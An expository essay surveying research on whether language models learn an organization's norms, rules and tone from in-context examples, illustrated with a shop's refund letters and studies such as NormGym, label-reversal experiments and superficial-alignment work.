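They proved this for an idealized case. Each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a word at each step, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. The language model is assumed to fit its training data perfectly. With enough examples, its predictions become as good as possible, provided the evidence for the right concept within each example outweighs the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. They also trained small models on artificial text with five concepts, and accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. This suggests that letters that include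 the full complaint make better examples than one-line summaries.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Even the small models departed from the ideal in some ways. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, though their order should not matter to a reader who treats the letters as separate cases.

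In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a test that doesn't require knowing a model's priors. They gave models some data, such as 50 coin flips, and had them generate more. Flips that a model makes up contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's predictions shouldn't drift on average as it generates them. Most models passed with short runs of coin flips but failed more often with long ones, and most failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve. The researchers concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, although the models they tested, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

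Later results fit the Bayesian account better. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and that their errors came mainly from poor priors. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. Their estimates of the coin's bias usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently became far too confident.

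Coin flips are very different from complaints, so the figure of 0.89 is not a forecast of how any model will behave. The calculation is more useful for deciding which letters to add. If the overconfidence seen with coin flips also occurs with complaints, a large model might become nearly certain of a rule after one striking letter, even one that records a staff mistake.

### Familiar norms and peculiar ones

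One contrasting letter was enough for the advice rule only because the rule's prior was 0.3. Suppose instead that the shop pays only if the assistant who gave the bad advice still works there. A reader might give that rule a prior of one in a thousand. If each new letter is 19 times as probable under this rule as under its rivals, the posterior is about 0.02 after one letter, 0.27 after two and 0.87 after three. An ideal reader can therefore learn even a very odd norm from a few good examples.

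Real models seem to need many more. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied behaviour that a model was capable of but initially unlikely to produce. One task was to label sentences from financial news after the researchers had swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and gave it up to 128 examples. Their account uses Bayes' rule in logarithms, so that evidence adds to the prior:

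log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

For an ideal reader, ten equally informative examples contribute ten times as much as one. In the model, the total contribution grew more slowly than the number of examples. The model's behaviour changed little at first, then quickly, then levelled off, and the change could take dozens of examples. A manager who sees no effect from five letters may therefore have tried too few, and might wrongly conclude that the model can't learn her norm from letters.

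Examples cannot teach a model a rule whose prior probability is zero, however many there are. When Xie and colleagues tested a small model on concepts absent from its training, it failed regardless of the number of examples. This result may not apply to an organization's unusual norms, because the training data in that experiment contained only five concepts. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), models trained on a narrow range of tasks behave as though any new task must be one from their training. With more varied training, they come to behave as though it could be any task of the same general kind. Commercial models have had extremely varied training, and the rule about the assistant consists of familiar ideas, so its prior in such a model is probably low but not zero.

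### Examples chosen to teach

The calculation so far has assumed that the reader learns nothing from which letters are in the file. If the reader knows how the letters were chosen, the selection is evidence too. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe the "size principle", which applies when examples are random draws from a concept. The numbers 2 and 8 are both even and both powers of two, but they are stronger evidence for powers of two, because there are fewer of those and two random even numbers would be less likely to both be among them.

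The principle could change the result for the eight letters. Suppose they are a random sample of all the shop's refunds, and 60% of complaints involve small sums while 40% involve bad advice. The advice rule is then the narrower one, and each letter favours it by 1.5 to 1. After eight letters its probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.92. If the percentages were reversed, it would fall to about 0.02. A reader who doesn't know these percentages, or how the manager picked the letters, has no good reason to raise or lower the probability.

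A good teacher doesn't draw at random. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) summarizes a model by Patrick Shafto and colleagues in which teacher and student each take the other into account:

*P*(teacher picks example | concept) ∝ *P*(student infers concept | example)^α

*P*(student infers concept | example) ∝ *P*(teacher picks example | concept) × *P*(concept)

The teacher favours examples that lead the student to the right concept, and a larger α makes this preference stronger. The student knows this and asks why the teacher picked these examples and not others. To teach "even numbers", for instance, 2, 18 and 202 are a much better choice than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets are equally likely if the numbers are drawn at random with replacement.

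That illustration comes from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), who asked in *Showing versus Doing* whether people behave differently when they are teaching a task than when they are just doing it. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. On average, those who were showing chose a route that ruled out the other goals 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

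In another experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it made detours across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth for emphasis, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard learning algorithm, which worked out the value of the tiles better from the demonstrations. The algorithm didn't take into account that these routes were meant to teach, so the benefit came from the routes themselves.

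The staff wrote the refund letters to settle complaints and had no reason to make the rule clear to a stranger. A manager who wanted to teach the rule would include awkward refusals and expensive refunds, and could write them herself if the file had none. Including them should help even if the model does not infer that she chose them.

A model that assumes a teacher chose its examples may do worse when they come from an ordinary file. The assumption would be reasonable, since developers usually choose the examples in a prompt. But if the model believes that someone carefully picked eight small refunds, it will think the small amounts matter.

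### The same problem for people

A sceptic might argue that examples can't convey a norm, because any set of examples fits countless rules. On this view, a model that imitates the examples can have learned only their style.

This argument proves too much, because it would also mean that people cannot learn norms from cases, and they do. A new employee reading the same eight letters faces just as many possible rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Paul Boghossian observed that Kripke's reasoning, if it works at all, works against anything that has content, "whether it was mental or not". If underdetermination kept a model from learning the norm, it would also keep it from learning the tone. Eight warm letters fit "always be warm", but they also fit "be warm when paying and curt when refusing", and the file contains no refusal that would decide between them.

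The rule a learner infers from examples depends on which rules it finds plausible to begin with, and people and models can be compared directly on this. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, wrote sentences with two features that could each explain a label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. As the number of labelled examples grew from zero to twenty, the best model identified the intended feature significantly more often than the human participants did. All the models fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner.

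Models sometimes prefer a deeper feature to a shallower one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models strongly preferred sentiment to superficial features such as punctuation. Instructions could shift such preferences, but strong preferences were difficult to overcome.

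The sceptic's better argument is that models and people find different rules plausible. *CogGym* (2026) includes a game in which players see the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judge whether 41 is likely to come from the same source. Only 2 of 11 people thought so, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run because all the numbers were odd. The people hedged between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", while the models committed to the first simple rule that fitted. The researchers picked this case because it shows a large disagreement, so it isn't typical. But a model shown an organization's refund decisions could likewise settle on "refund sums under 50 pounds" because that rule is simple and fits the examples.

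Spangher and colleagues provide broader evidence from an experiment in which one model labelled texts according to a concept and another tried to work out the concept from the labels. They point out that people pointing at coloured objects face the same ambiguity, and overcome it because they already share a limited stock of likely concepts. Of the 1,200 concepts tested, the ones that models seemed least able to pass on involved identity and awareness of social groups, such as a comic voice. Adding examples to the message helped only a little. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with. An organization whose norms depend on this kind of shared understanding, such as what counts as a joke in poor taste, has more reason to worry than a shop with a rule about bad advice.

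A newcomer who is unsure which rule applies can also ask. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that models can often resolve an ambiguous task by asking the user informative questions. The manager could tell a model in a few seconds whether she would have paid those eight customers if the mistake had been their own.

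## Experiments with a hidden rule or norm

A reader who has only the shop's eight letters can't check a guess about the rule behind them. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing a rule, producing examples that follow it, and comparing a model's answers with the ones the rule requires. The early experiments on few-shot prompting were cruder and only changed the answers in ordinary examples.

### Scrambled and reversed labels

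*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested whether models learn a task from their examples by checking whether wrong examples lower their scores. Models received 16 examples of a task with the correct labels replaced by random ones, so a glowing review was as likely to be labeled "negative" as "positive". Scores usually fell by 5 points or less. Some models kept more than 90% of the benefit of having examples even when every label was wrong.

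Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels on the in-context examples. They still graded the test questions by the correct answers, so a model that followed the examples would get most questions wrong. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% correct to 22.5%, while small models' answers hardly changed. The researchers also tried meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Large models did nearly as well with these as with real words, so they must have learned from the examples what each label meant.

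One study seemed to show that models ignore the labels in their examples, and the other that large models follow them even when the labels are wrong. Kossen and colleagues offered several reasons for the disagreement. The first study used 16 examples in most of its experiments, and random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. It also measured accuracy but not the models' confidence, which often drops well before the answer changes. On some of the tasks, the models may have done little better than chance anyway.

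Random and reversed labels also give a reader different evidence. Because random labels follow no rule, a sensible reader might ignore them and fall back on the usual meaning of "positive", whereas reversed labels follow a clear but odd rule.

Kossen and colleagues tested models on data that could not have been in their training set: private messages between two of the researchers. They asked the models to identify who wrote each message, and the models did much better than chance. This is good evidence that models can learn from a prompt, but these models learned how two people write, and few people doubt that a model can pick up style from examples.

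Another of Wei and colleagues' results is more relevant to an organization whose norms go against common practice. They compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had extra training in following instructions. With all labels reversed, the ordinary models scored as low as 31%, which means they mostly followed the examples. The instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. They were better at learning what "foo" meant but less likely to treat "positive" as meaning "negative". Commercial assistants also have extensive training in following instructions, though today's are far more capable than those of 2023.

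### Right answers and wrong rules

A model can label cases correctly without having found the rule behind the labels. Liu and colleagues tested for both by asking models to label new cases and to state the rule. They checked that only one rule fit their examples, so ambiguous examples couldn't explain a wrong statement of the rule.

Each case in the experiment had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high. A hidden concept depended on a few of these attributes. For example, a case might qualify only if one attribute was high and another was low or medium. Other concepts required a case to meet at least one of several conditions, or at least a certain number of them. The researchers made 48 concepts and gave the models 100 or 200 labelled cases for each.

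Four open models released in 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, labelled 67–83% of new cases correctly in the tests, where guessing would give 50%. They never stated the whole concept correctly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and concept type, and did so 6% of the time in the other. Applying the concepts they stated to the new cases gave only 50–63% correct answers, and reversed about a third of the answers the models had got right without stating a rule.

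The models' mistakes were mostly to include too much in their rules. On average they named between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes as relevant, which is nearly all of them. A model that treated the shop's letters this way might report that the shop refunds polite customers who lost less than 50 pounds by following its advice. This fits all eight letters, but under that rule the customer who lost 400 pounds would not get a refund.

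The researchers then gave the models parts of the answer. Naming the relevant attributes helped with concepts that required every condition to hold, but hardly at all with the other types. When the researchers also gave the correct levels, and the number of conditions where that mattered, the models recovered the concept in 81–100% of cases. But when they added one unnecessary level to each condition, recovery fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. Mistral Small's recovery rate fell from 100% to 16% on concepts that required at least one condition to hold.

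The examples were still in the prompt and contradicted the needless detail, so the models could have corrected it. They may have relied on the hint because the prompt presented it as fact, which isn't unreasonable. Still, a manager who puts a slightly inaccurate summary above her letters shouldn't count on the model to correct it from the letters.

These are older models, and a current model that reasons at length might do much better on such a tidy puzzle. The difficulty also doesn't seem inherent to language models. After the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar puzzles, it labelled 98% of new cases correctly and recovered 97% of the concepts. It did about as well on types of concept it hadn't been trained on. Asking models without this training to reason step by step did not consistently improve their results.

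An earlier study, *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap with only five examples. It used rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time but gave the correct new list 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%.

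A single list is easier to guess correctly than a whole rule, so Li and colleagues tested whether guessing explained the gap in accuracy between the two tasks. They altered one example so that it broke the rule, which should have made little difference if models were mostly guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by roughly three-quarters on both tasks. Claude 3.5 lost about 80% of its accuracy at stating rules and 66% at producing lists, so guessing may explain a little of its gap but not most of it.

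Li and colleagues think that models often answer by comparing the new case with the examples most like it. Someone who has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] can make a good guess about [3, 4, 7] without knowing the rule. The models did better when given such similar examples, but only on cases close to them. Asking a model to work out a rule first and then apply it could lower accuracy. In one comparison, accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56%.

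The gap was much smaller when the same rules appeared in everyday stories, such as one about trading goods. GPT-4o did worse at both tasks, stating 32% of these rules and answering 37% of the questions correctly. A complaint to a shop is more like these stories than like a list of digits.

A model can take up a norm, as defined here, without being able to state it, since the shop's own staff may follow the norm without being able to put it into words. Relying on similarity to the examples is more worrying, because the request for 30 pounds is close in size to those in the eight letters, and a model that relies on this similarity will pay it.

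### Copying the closest example

A model that copies its closest example and one that works from a rule will often give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used made-up words to create a discriminating case. One prompt establishes four endings: *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It then shows three of the four combinations:

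| Meaning | Word |
|---|---|
| one small gib | gib-il-um |
| many small voks | vok-il-nak |
| one big zud | zud-or-um |
| many big wugs | ? |

Combining the endings gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings of the closest example, the big zud, gives *wug-or-um*. The endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't rely on memory.

The researchers compared how much probability 17 open models gave to these two answers. Six strongly favoured the copied word, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, combined the endings.

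Training could teach a model to combine instead of copy, but only through practice. Yang and colleagues continued training a small model, replacing 3% of the text with documents that defined word endings and then gave exercises in using them. The model soon stopped copying and produced the correct words. Passages that only contained definitions didn't have this effect, and penalizing the parts of a model that favoured copying didn't help it produce the right word either. The new skill was also limited to the kind of exercise the model had practised. Success at word puzzles may therefore not carry over to complaints, so a shop would need to test its model on complaints to find out whether it copies.

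This test is easier than the shop's in one respect, because the prompt defines the endings. The copying models had the information they needed to answer correctly but still gave more weight to a similar case.

### Naming the rule and ignoring it

Models can also find a rule and then fail to use it. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) made pictures in which two cues pointed to different objects. In one set, each picture showed one object with the name of another printed across it. Four open models that process both images and text had to choose from 16 objects. When a written instruction told them to go by the printed name, they did so more than 98% of the time.

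The researchers then replaced the instruction with five solved examples in which the correct answer always matched the printed word. When asked what pattern the examples followed, the models named the text rule in 74–100% of their explanations, but they chose the object named in the text in only 3–35% of cases.

The models' stated rules were better than their answers here, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. If the manager asks a model what her letters have in common and it replies that she pays when the shop's advice was wrong, she learns that the model can find the norm, but not that it will refuse the 30 pounds. The vision models were fairly small, and pictures may pose a special difficulty, so the gap may be a different size for letters.

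The wording of an instruction can also account for some of the success that people credit to the examples. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model solved picture puzzles followed by a new one. The model scored 78.3% when the question hinted at the task, for instance by asking for the mathematical result of a blue number and a red number, but 44.8% when the question was only an instruction to look at the examples and answer. The model could learn from examples, since it got nearly everything right when they came as text.

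Stronger models performed unevenly on these tasks. With no hint in the instruction, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.6% on a task about shapes and 36.1% on one with clocks. If the shop's prompt says "check whether our advice caused the loss" and the decisions in a trial are good, that sentence may be the only reason they are good, and the letters may have affected only the tone.

### NormGym: learning from a community

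Norms differ from puzzles in that people object when someone breaks a norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether a model can learn a norm by joining a community that enforces it.

The community lives on a grid laid out as a café, a library or one of eight other places. The model controls a newcomer among six to ten characters, and simple programs control the rest. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Characters can break it, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step. If the offender is the newcomer, it also loses points.

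The researchers wrote 50 norms and made them arbitrary on purpose, so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling good manners. The norms belong to four families:

- **Access** norms limit where people may go. In one community, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** norms limit how or when they may move, for instance only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** norms govern queues, which may have to bend or zigzag away from the counter.
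- **Allocation** norms share out seats, doors and space, sometimes according to the colour of a person's shirt.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in one place. At each step it sees what everyone does and who gets a red cross, chooses a move, and writes down its current belief about the norm. It then takes a series of tests using its final belief, which it can no longer revise. The tests have new starting positions and goals, and half use a layout the newcomer hasn't seen. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so every test is a kind of discriminating case. Joint success means completing the whole task without violating the norm.

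| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
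| Best human result | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its tasks in the familiar layout, so it had little trouble navigating. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so it could follow the norms quite well once it knew them, and most of its failures came from not learning them. However, scores fell only slightly in new layouts, which suggests that the two strongest models learned more than a list of safe squares.

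Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts, and the table gives the best human result for each. This shows that the tasks are possible but not how well a typical person does.

### What the newcomers learned from

The models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms and getting red crosses. Li and colleagues looked at what happened just before a belief improved and found that the models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing someone else get a red cross, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. Most human participants said they relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

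In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves, and none drew a red cross. The model kept the inferred rule until one of its own moves drew a penalty.

We would expect some of this difference from any learner, because a red cross marks a particular move as forbidden, while an acceptable move only rules out the norms that would have forbidden it. The set-up also favoured learning from violations, because the model had a permanent record of them but could see only the last ten steps of everything else. But this can't be the whole explanation, because at the average rate in that run, about 30 moves that contradicted the model's belief would have been visible at any time.

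This matters for few-shot prompting because the examples in a prompt usually show other people's correct behaviour. The shop's letters record eight decisions that nobody objected to. If models learn from letters as they did in the café, a ninth similar letter will add little. A draft that the manager rejected should be more useful, especially if the model wrote it and her correction stays in the prompt.

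That assumption is very uncertain because the two situations differ. A prompt presents its letters as examples to follow, pairs each with the complaint that led to it, and keeps them all in view. The newcomer had to pick out what mattered from a crowd while doing something else. But in both cases the learner has to notice what people don't do, and the 173 ignored moves suggest that models are poor at this.

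The researchers trained a small open model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Joint success rose from zero to at most 13.7%, but the trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### Evidence against pure imitation

A newcomer could score well in the café by copying everyone else. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, Li and colleagues took the eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other characters an extra habit unrelated to the norm. No one received a red cross for lacking the habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm.

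This is good evidence that the model can separate a rule from a habit that everyone shares. But it covers only eight norms, all of which the model had already mastered, so it shows what happens when learning goes well. On the other two norms, the irrelevant habit brought the model's score below perfect.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, got a much less favourable result with norms in conversation. A newcomer joined a debate about hard exam questions, and the other members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm about how to write. One norm required messages of more than 400 words, and another required the invented word "brimble" in place of "because". A newcomer who broke the norm got the reply "No response." and had to work out what was wrong.

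Memory of the last ten debates wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn such norms, even with a version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a step in which a model revised the newcomer's message before it was sent. In the simplest version, it edited the message to match transcripts from the other members. In other versions, it first described the norm or compared accepted messages with rejected ones. These additions helped considerably, but success varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

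Next, the researchers gave individual members habits that the group didn't enforce. In one debate, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and members also liked to use another symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The model's description of the norm listed all four as requirements. The models that followed norms best also copied the most habits. Methods that compared accepted and rejected messages reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

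The models did not become more selective even when copying a habit left little room for the answer. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits that used many of them, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With Gemma 4 31B, their strongest model for revising messages, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. The researchers contrast this with findings that young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

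It isn't obvious why one study found so much more copying than the other. Feedback may be one reason, since a red cross shows exactly who broke the norm and when, while "No response." shows only that something in a long message was wrong. The models also differed, and the distractor test in the café included only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned. The type of norm may matter too, because every norm in the debates concerned the wording or form of a message, which made copying everything a fairly good way to comply.

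Refund letters combine both situations. Their tone and phrasing are like the debates, and a model does little harm if it copies one clerk's favourite joke along with the house style. The decision to pay is more like the choice of door in the café, because copying what usually happens can be wrong. A model may therefore copy the letters' wording too readily and still fail to learn from their decisions.

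### Made-up rules and real norms

Researchers made up the rules in these experiments, so they could count every mistake and be fairly sure that a model had learned the rule from its examples when it answered correctly. They can't do this with a real norm, because the model might already follow it. If a model refuses the customer who lost 30 pounds through his own mistake, it might have learned to do so from the letters, or it might have refused him without seeing any.

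The drawback of invented norms is that they are harder to learn than most real ones, which are already familiar to the model. A model needs much less evidence to adopt a familiar idea, such as paying for one's own bad advice, than to conclude that orange shirts leave by the left door. The NormGym scores may therefore understate how well models learn sensible norms. The experiments with reversed labels are a better comparison for a shop whose practice conflicts with what the model expects, and the instruction-trained models did badly in those experiments.

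Arbitrary norms also have no reasons behind them, or none that a newcomer could discover and extend to a new kind of case. So the café experiment can show whether a model learns what a community requires, but not whether it learns the reasons for a decision or which of two conflicting values should take priority.

Invented rules are also unusually exact. Liu and colleagues could say for every combination of attributes whether it belonged to the concept. The shop's staff might disagree about whether a shrug counts as advice, which would leave no correct answer to score against. Real communities also provide worse evidence about what they forbid than the café did, because real objections are rarer than red crosses and often come weeks later, if at all.

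Some of an organization's norms are arbitrary, though. The shop might require a second signature on refunds made on Fridays, for reasons everyone has forgotten. The experiments apply most directly to norms like this one, and they suggest that writing the norm down works better than leaving a model to infer it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of tests when it had to learn the norm for itself and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

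## Experiments on tone, character and stated reasons

Research on turning language models into assistants is more relevant to an organization's values than experiments with arbitrary norms can be. An assistant needs both a manner and values, and developers have tried to teach both by showing the model good answers.

### A thousand examples, then three

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. It may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Developers then train it to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests, a step researchers call alignment.

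In 2023, aligning a language model commonly required huge collections of examples and human ratings. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1,000 questions and answers. The questions varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. People compared the model with others on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%.

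The researchers took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its first training on raw text, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If in-context examples work the same way, the shop's letters can only select a way of writing the model already has.

Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed an assistant declining all or part of a request and explaining why. The model then answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the harmful purpose was only implied. Thirty prompts are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the model had learned what a refusal looks like better than when to refuse.

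URIAL, the method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), puts written instructions and the same three examples before every question, without changing the model's weights. Each example answer affirms the question, gives some background, lists points in detail, and ends with a summary and a safety warning. On 1,000 test instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their alignment-trained versions.

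Lin and colleagues also looked at where alignment changes a model's text. They went through an aligned model's answers one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and checked what the base model would have written next, given the same text so far. The base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and the aligned model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly ones the researchers called stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot".

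This count makes alignment look more superficial than it is. "Cannot" is a single token, but in a refusal everything after it depends on it. Two long letters to the customer who lost £30 through his own mistake, one paying him and one refusing, could both thank him for writing, describe his purchase and wish him well. They might differ only in the few tokens that state the decision, with "are happy to" in one and "cannot" in the other.

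### How much of alignment is restyling

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, found a way to measure the superficial part. A language model processes text through many layers, and the last one turns the result into a choice of token. They froze all of a base model except this last layer, then trained the layer to imitate an aligned model's choices. The altered model could word things differently but couldn't work through a question any differently. They compared it with other versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. These are the results for the version with 13 billion parameters:

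| Model | Maths problems correct | Answers both true and informative | Harmful answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | 23% | 0.80 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Base model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples | 11.4% | 51% | 0.82 |
| Base model with only its last layer retrained | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 |
| Aligned model | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 |

Retraining the last layer recovered 58% of alignment's improvement in maths and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness, averaged over two model sizes.

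One maths problem asked for the total cost of some pastries. The base model added up three prices without multiplying by the quantities. The restyled model set out the calculation step by step, as the aligned model did, which helped it get all three subtotals right. But it then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694.

Restyling recovered all of the improvement in safety, but this is weak evidence that a model's values are only a matter of style. The questions in the safety test were all harmful, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. A set of complaints in which every customer deserves a refund has the same weakness, because a model that always gave refunds would pass.

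Critics of the hypothesis pointed out that on many tasks models keep improving with a great deal of further training, which seems odd if they had the ability all along. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answered by restating the hypothesis in terms of program length. The complexity of a task *T* at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

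*C*(*T*, δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that can also use a model's weights, θ. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, this length is far smaller than the length without the weights. A prompt, a set of training examples and a change to the weights can each be part of a program, so their lengths can be compared.

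Programs as short as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. Base models could reach the same performance but often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Alignment training therefore often greatly reduced the program length needed, even if it mainly made existing abilities easier to reach.

Length isn't the shop's problem, since its eight letters are already many times longer than the norm they leave out.

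### Copying one person's voice

The simple view that examples teach only style assumes that they teach style well. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Catch Me If You Can?*, using the writing of 400 ordinary people. A model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text. Software that judges whether two texts have the same author then compared the imitation with the original. The table shows how often the software accepted imitations by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the person's own writing.

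| Type of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| Company emails | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Reddit posts | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Blogs | 10.4% | 21.3% |

The high score for news is weak evidence of successful imitation, because the software also accepted 94% of articles by a model that had never seen the journalist's writing. It was probably responding partly to the topic. The samples made more difference for the other kinds of writing, but blog imitations still failed about four times in five.

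Using ten samples instead of two barely helped. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. In a follow-up test with emails, a second program listed the real author among its top five guesses for 36% of imitations when the samples were chosen this way, compared with 69% when they were not. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow choice of topics hides the variety that makes a writer recognizable. A manager who wants the house voice might therefore do better with letters about many subjects, even though refund letters are the obvious choice for teaching refund decisions.

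These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at imitation. But company emails are more like refund letters than blogs are, and even these older models imitated the emails fairly well.

Whether an imitation succeeds also depends on who reads it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges compared imitations of an author's writing by AI with imitations by people with graduate training in writing. When the AI relied on in-context prompting, expert judges preferred the human's passage for quality 82.7% of the time, and lay judges 44.0%. For faithfulness to the author's style, experts preferred the human's passage 72.0% of the time, and lay judges 52.7%. When the AI was instead fine-tuned on the author's work, the difference between the two groups on quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

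*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) suggests why experts were so much harder to please. Their ratings of quality and style had a correlation of 0.64 with in-context prompting, but only 0.39 with fine-tuned models. The experts probably noticed clichés and heavy-handed explanation in the prompted texts and marked them down for both quality and style. General readers may have judged more by grammar, clarity and flow.

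Customers are general readers of refund letters, so their approval is poor evidence that a model has learned even the shop's voice.

### The right tone in the wrong place

Organizations, like other groups, have unwritten rules about writing that outsiders break without knowing it. Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, interviewed ten researchers who write for more than one academic field. One had upset reviewers by using the word "minorities", which marked the researcher as an outsider. Nine said that moving a paper to a new field meant changing which contributions to emphasize, so what looks like presentation often reflects what the field values.

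Bhatt and colleagues then had five models rewrite the introductions of papers to suit other fields. The models nearly always moved the vocabulary in the right direction, but in most other respects they made the same changes for every field. For example, they always shortened the text. This seemed like adaptation when the target field was language technology, where introductions are shorter than average, but it was a mistake for machine learning, where they are longer.

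The models are all old now, and they had only the name of the target field, with no sample papers. The result is still useful because it shows the habits that examples have to overcome.

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, did a similar experiment with newer models and 207 Reddit communities. They collected popular comments on pandemic news from 2020 and had two Gemini models comment on the same articles. The models received the article alone, the article and the community's name, or both of these plus the community's description of itself. In the third condition, the models also had to reason step by step about the community's values.

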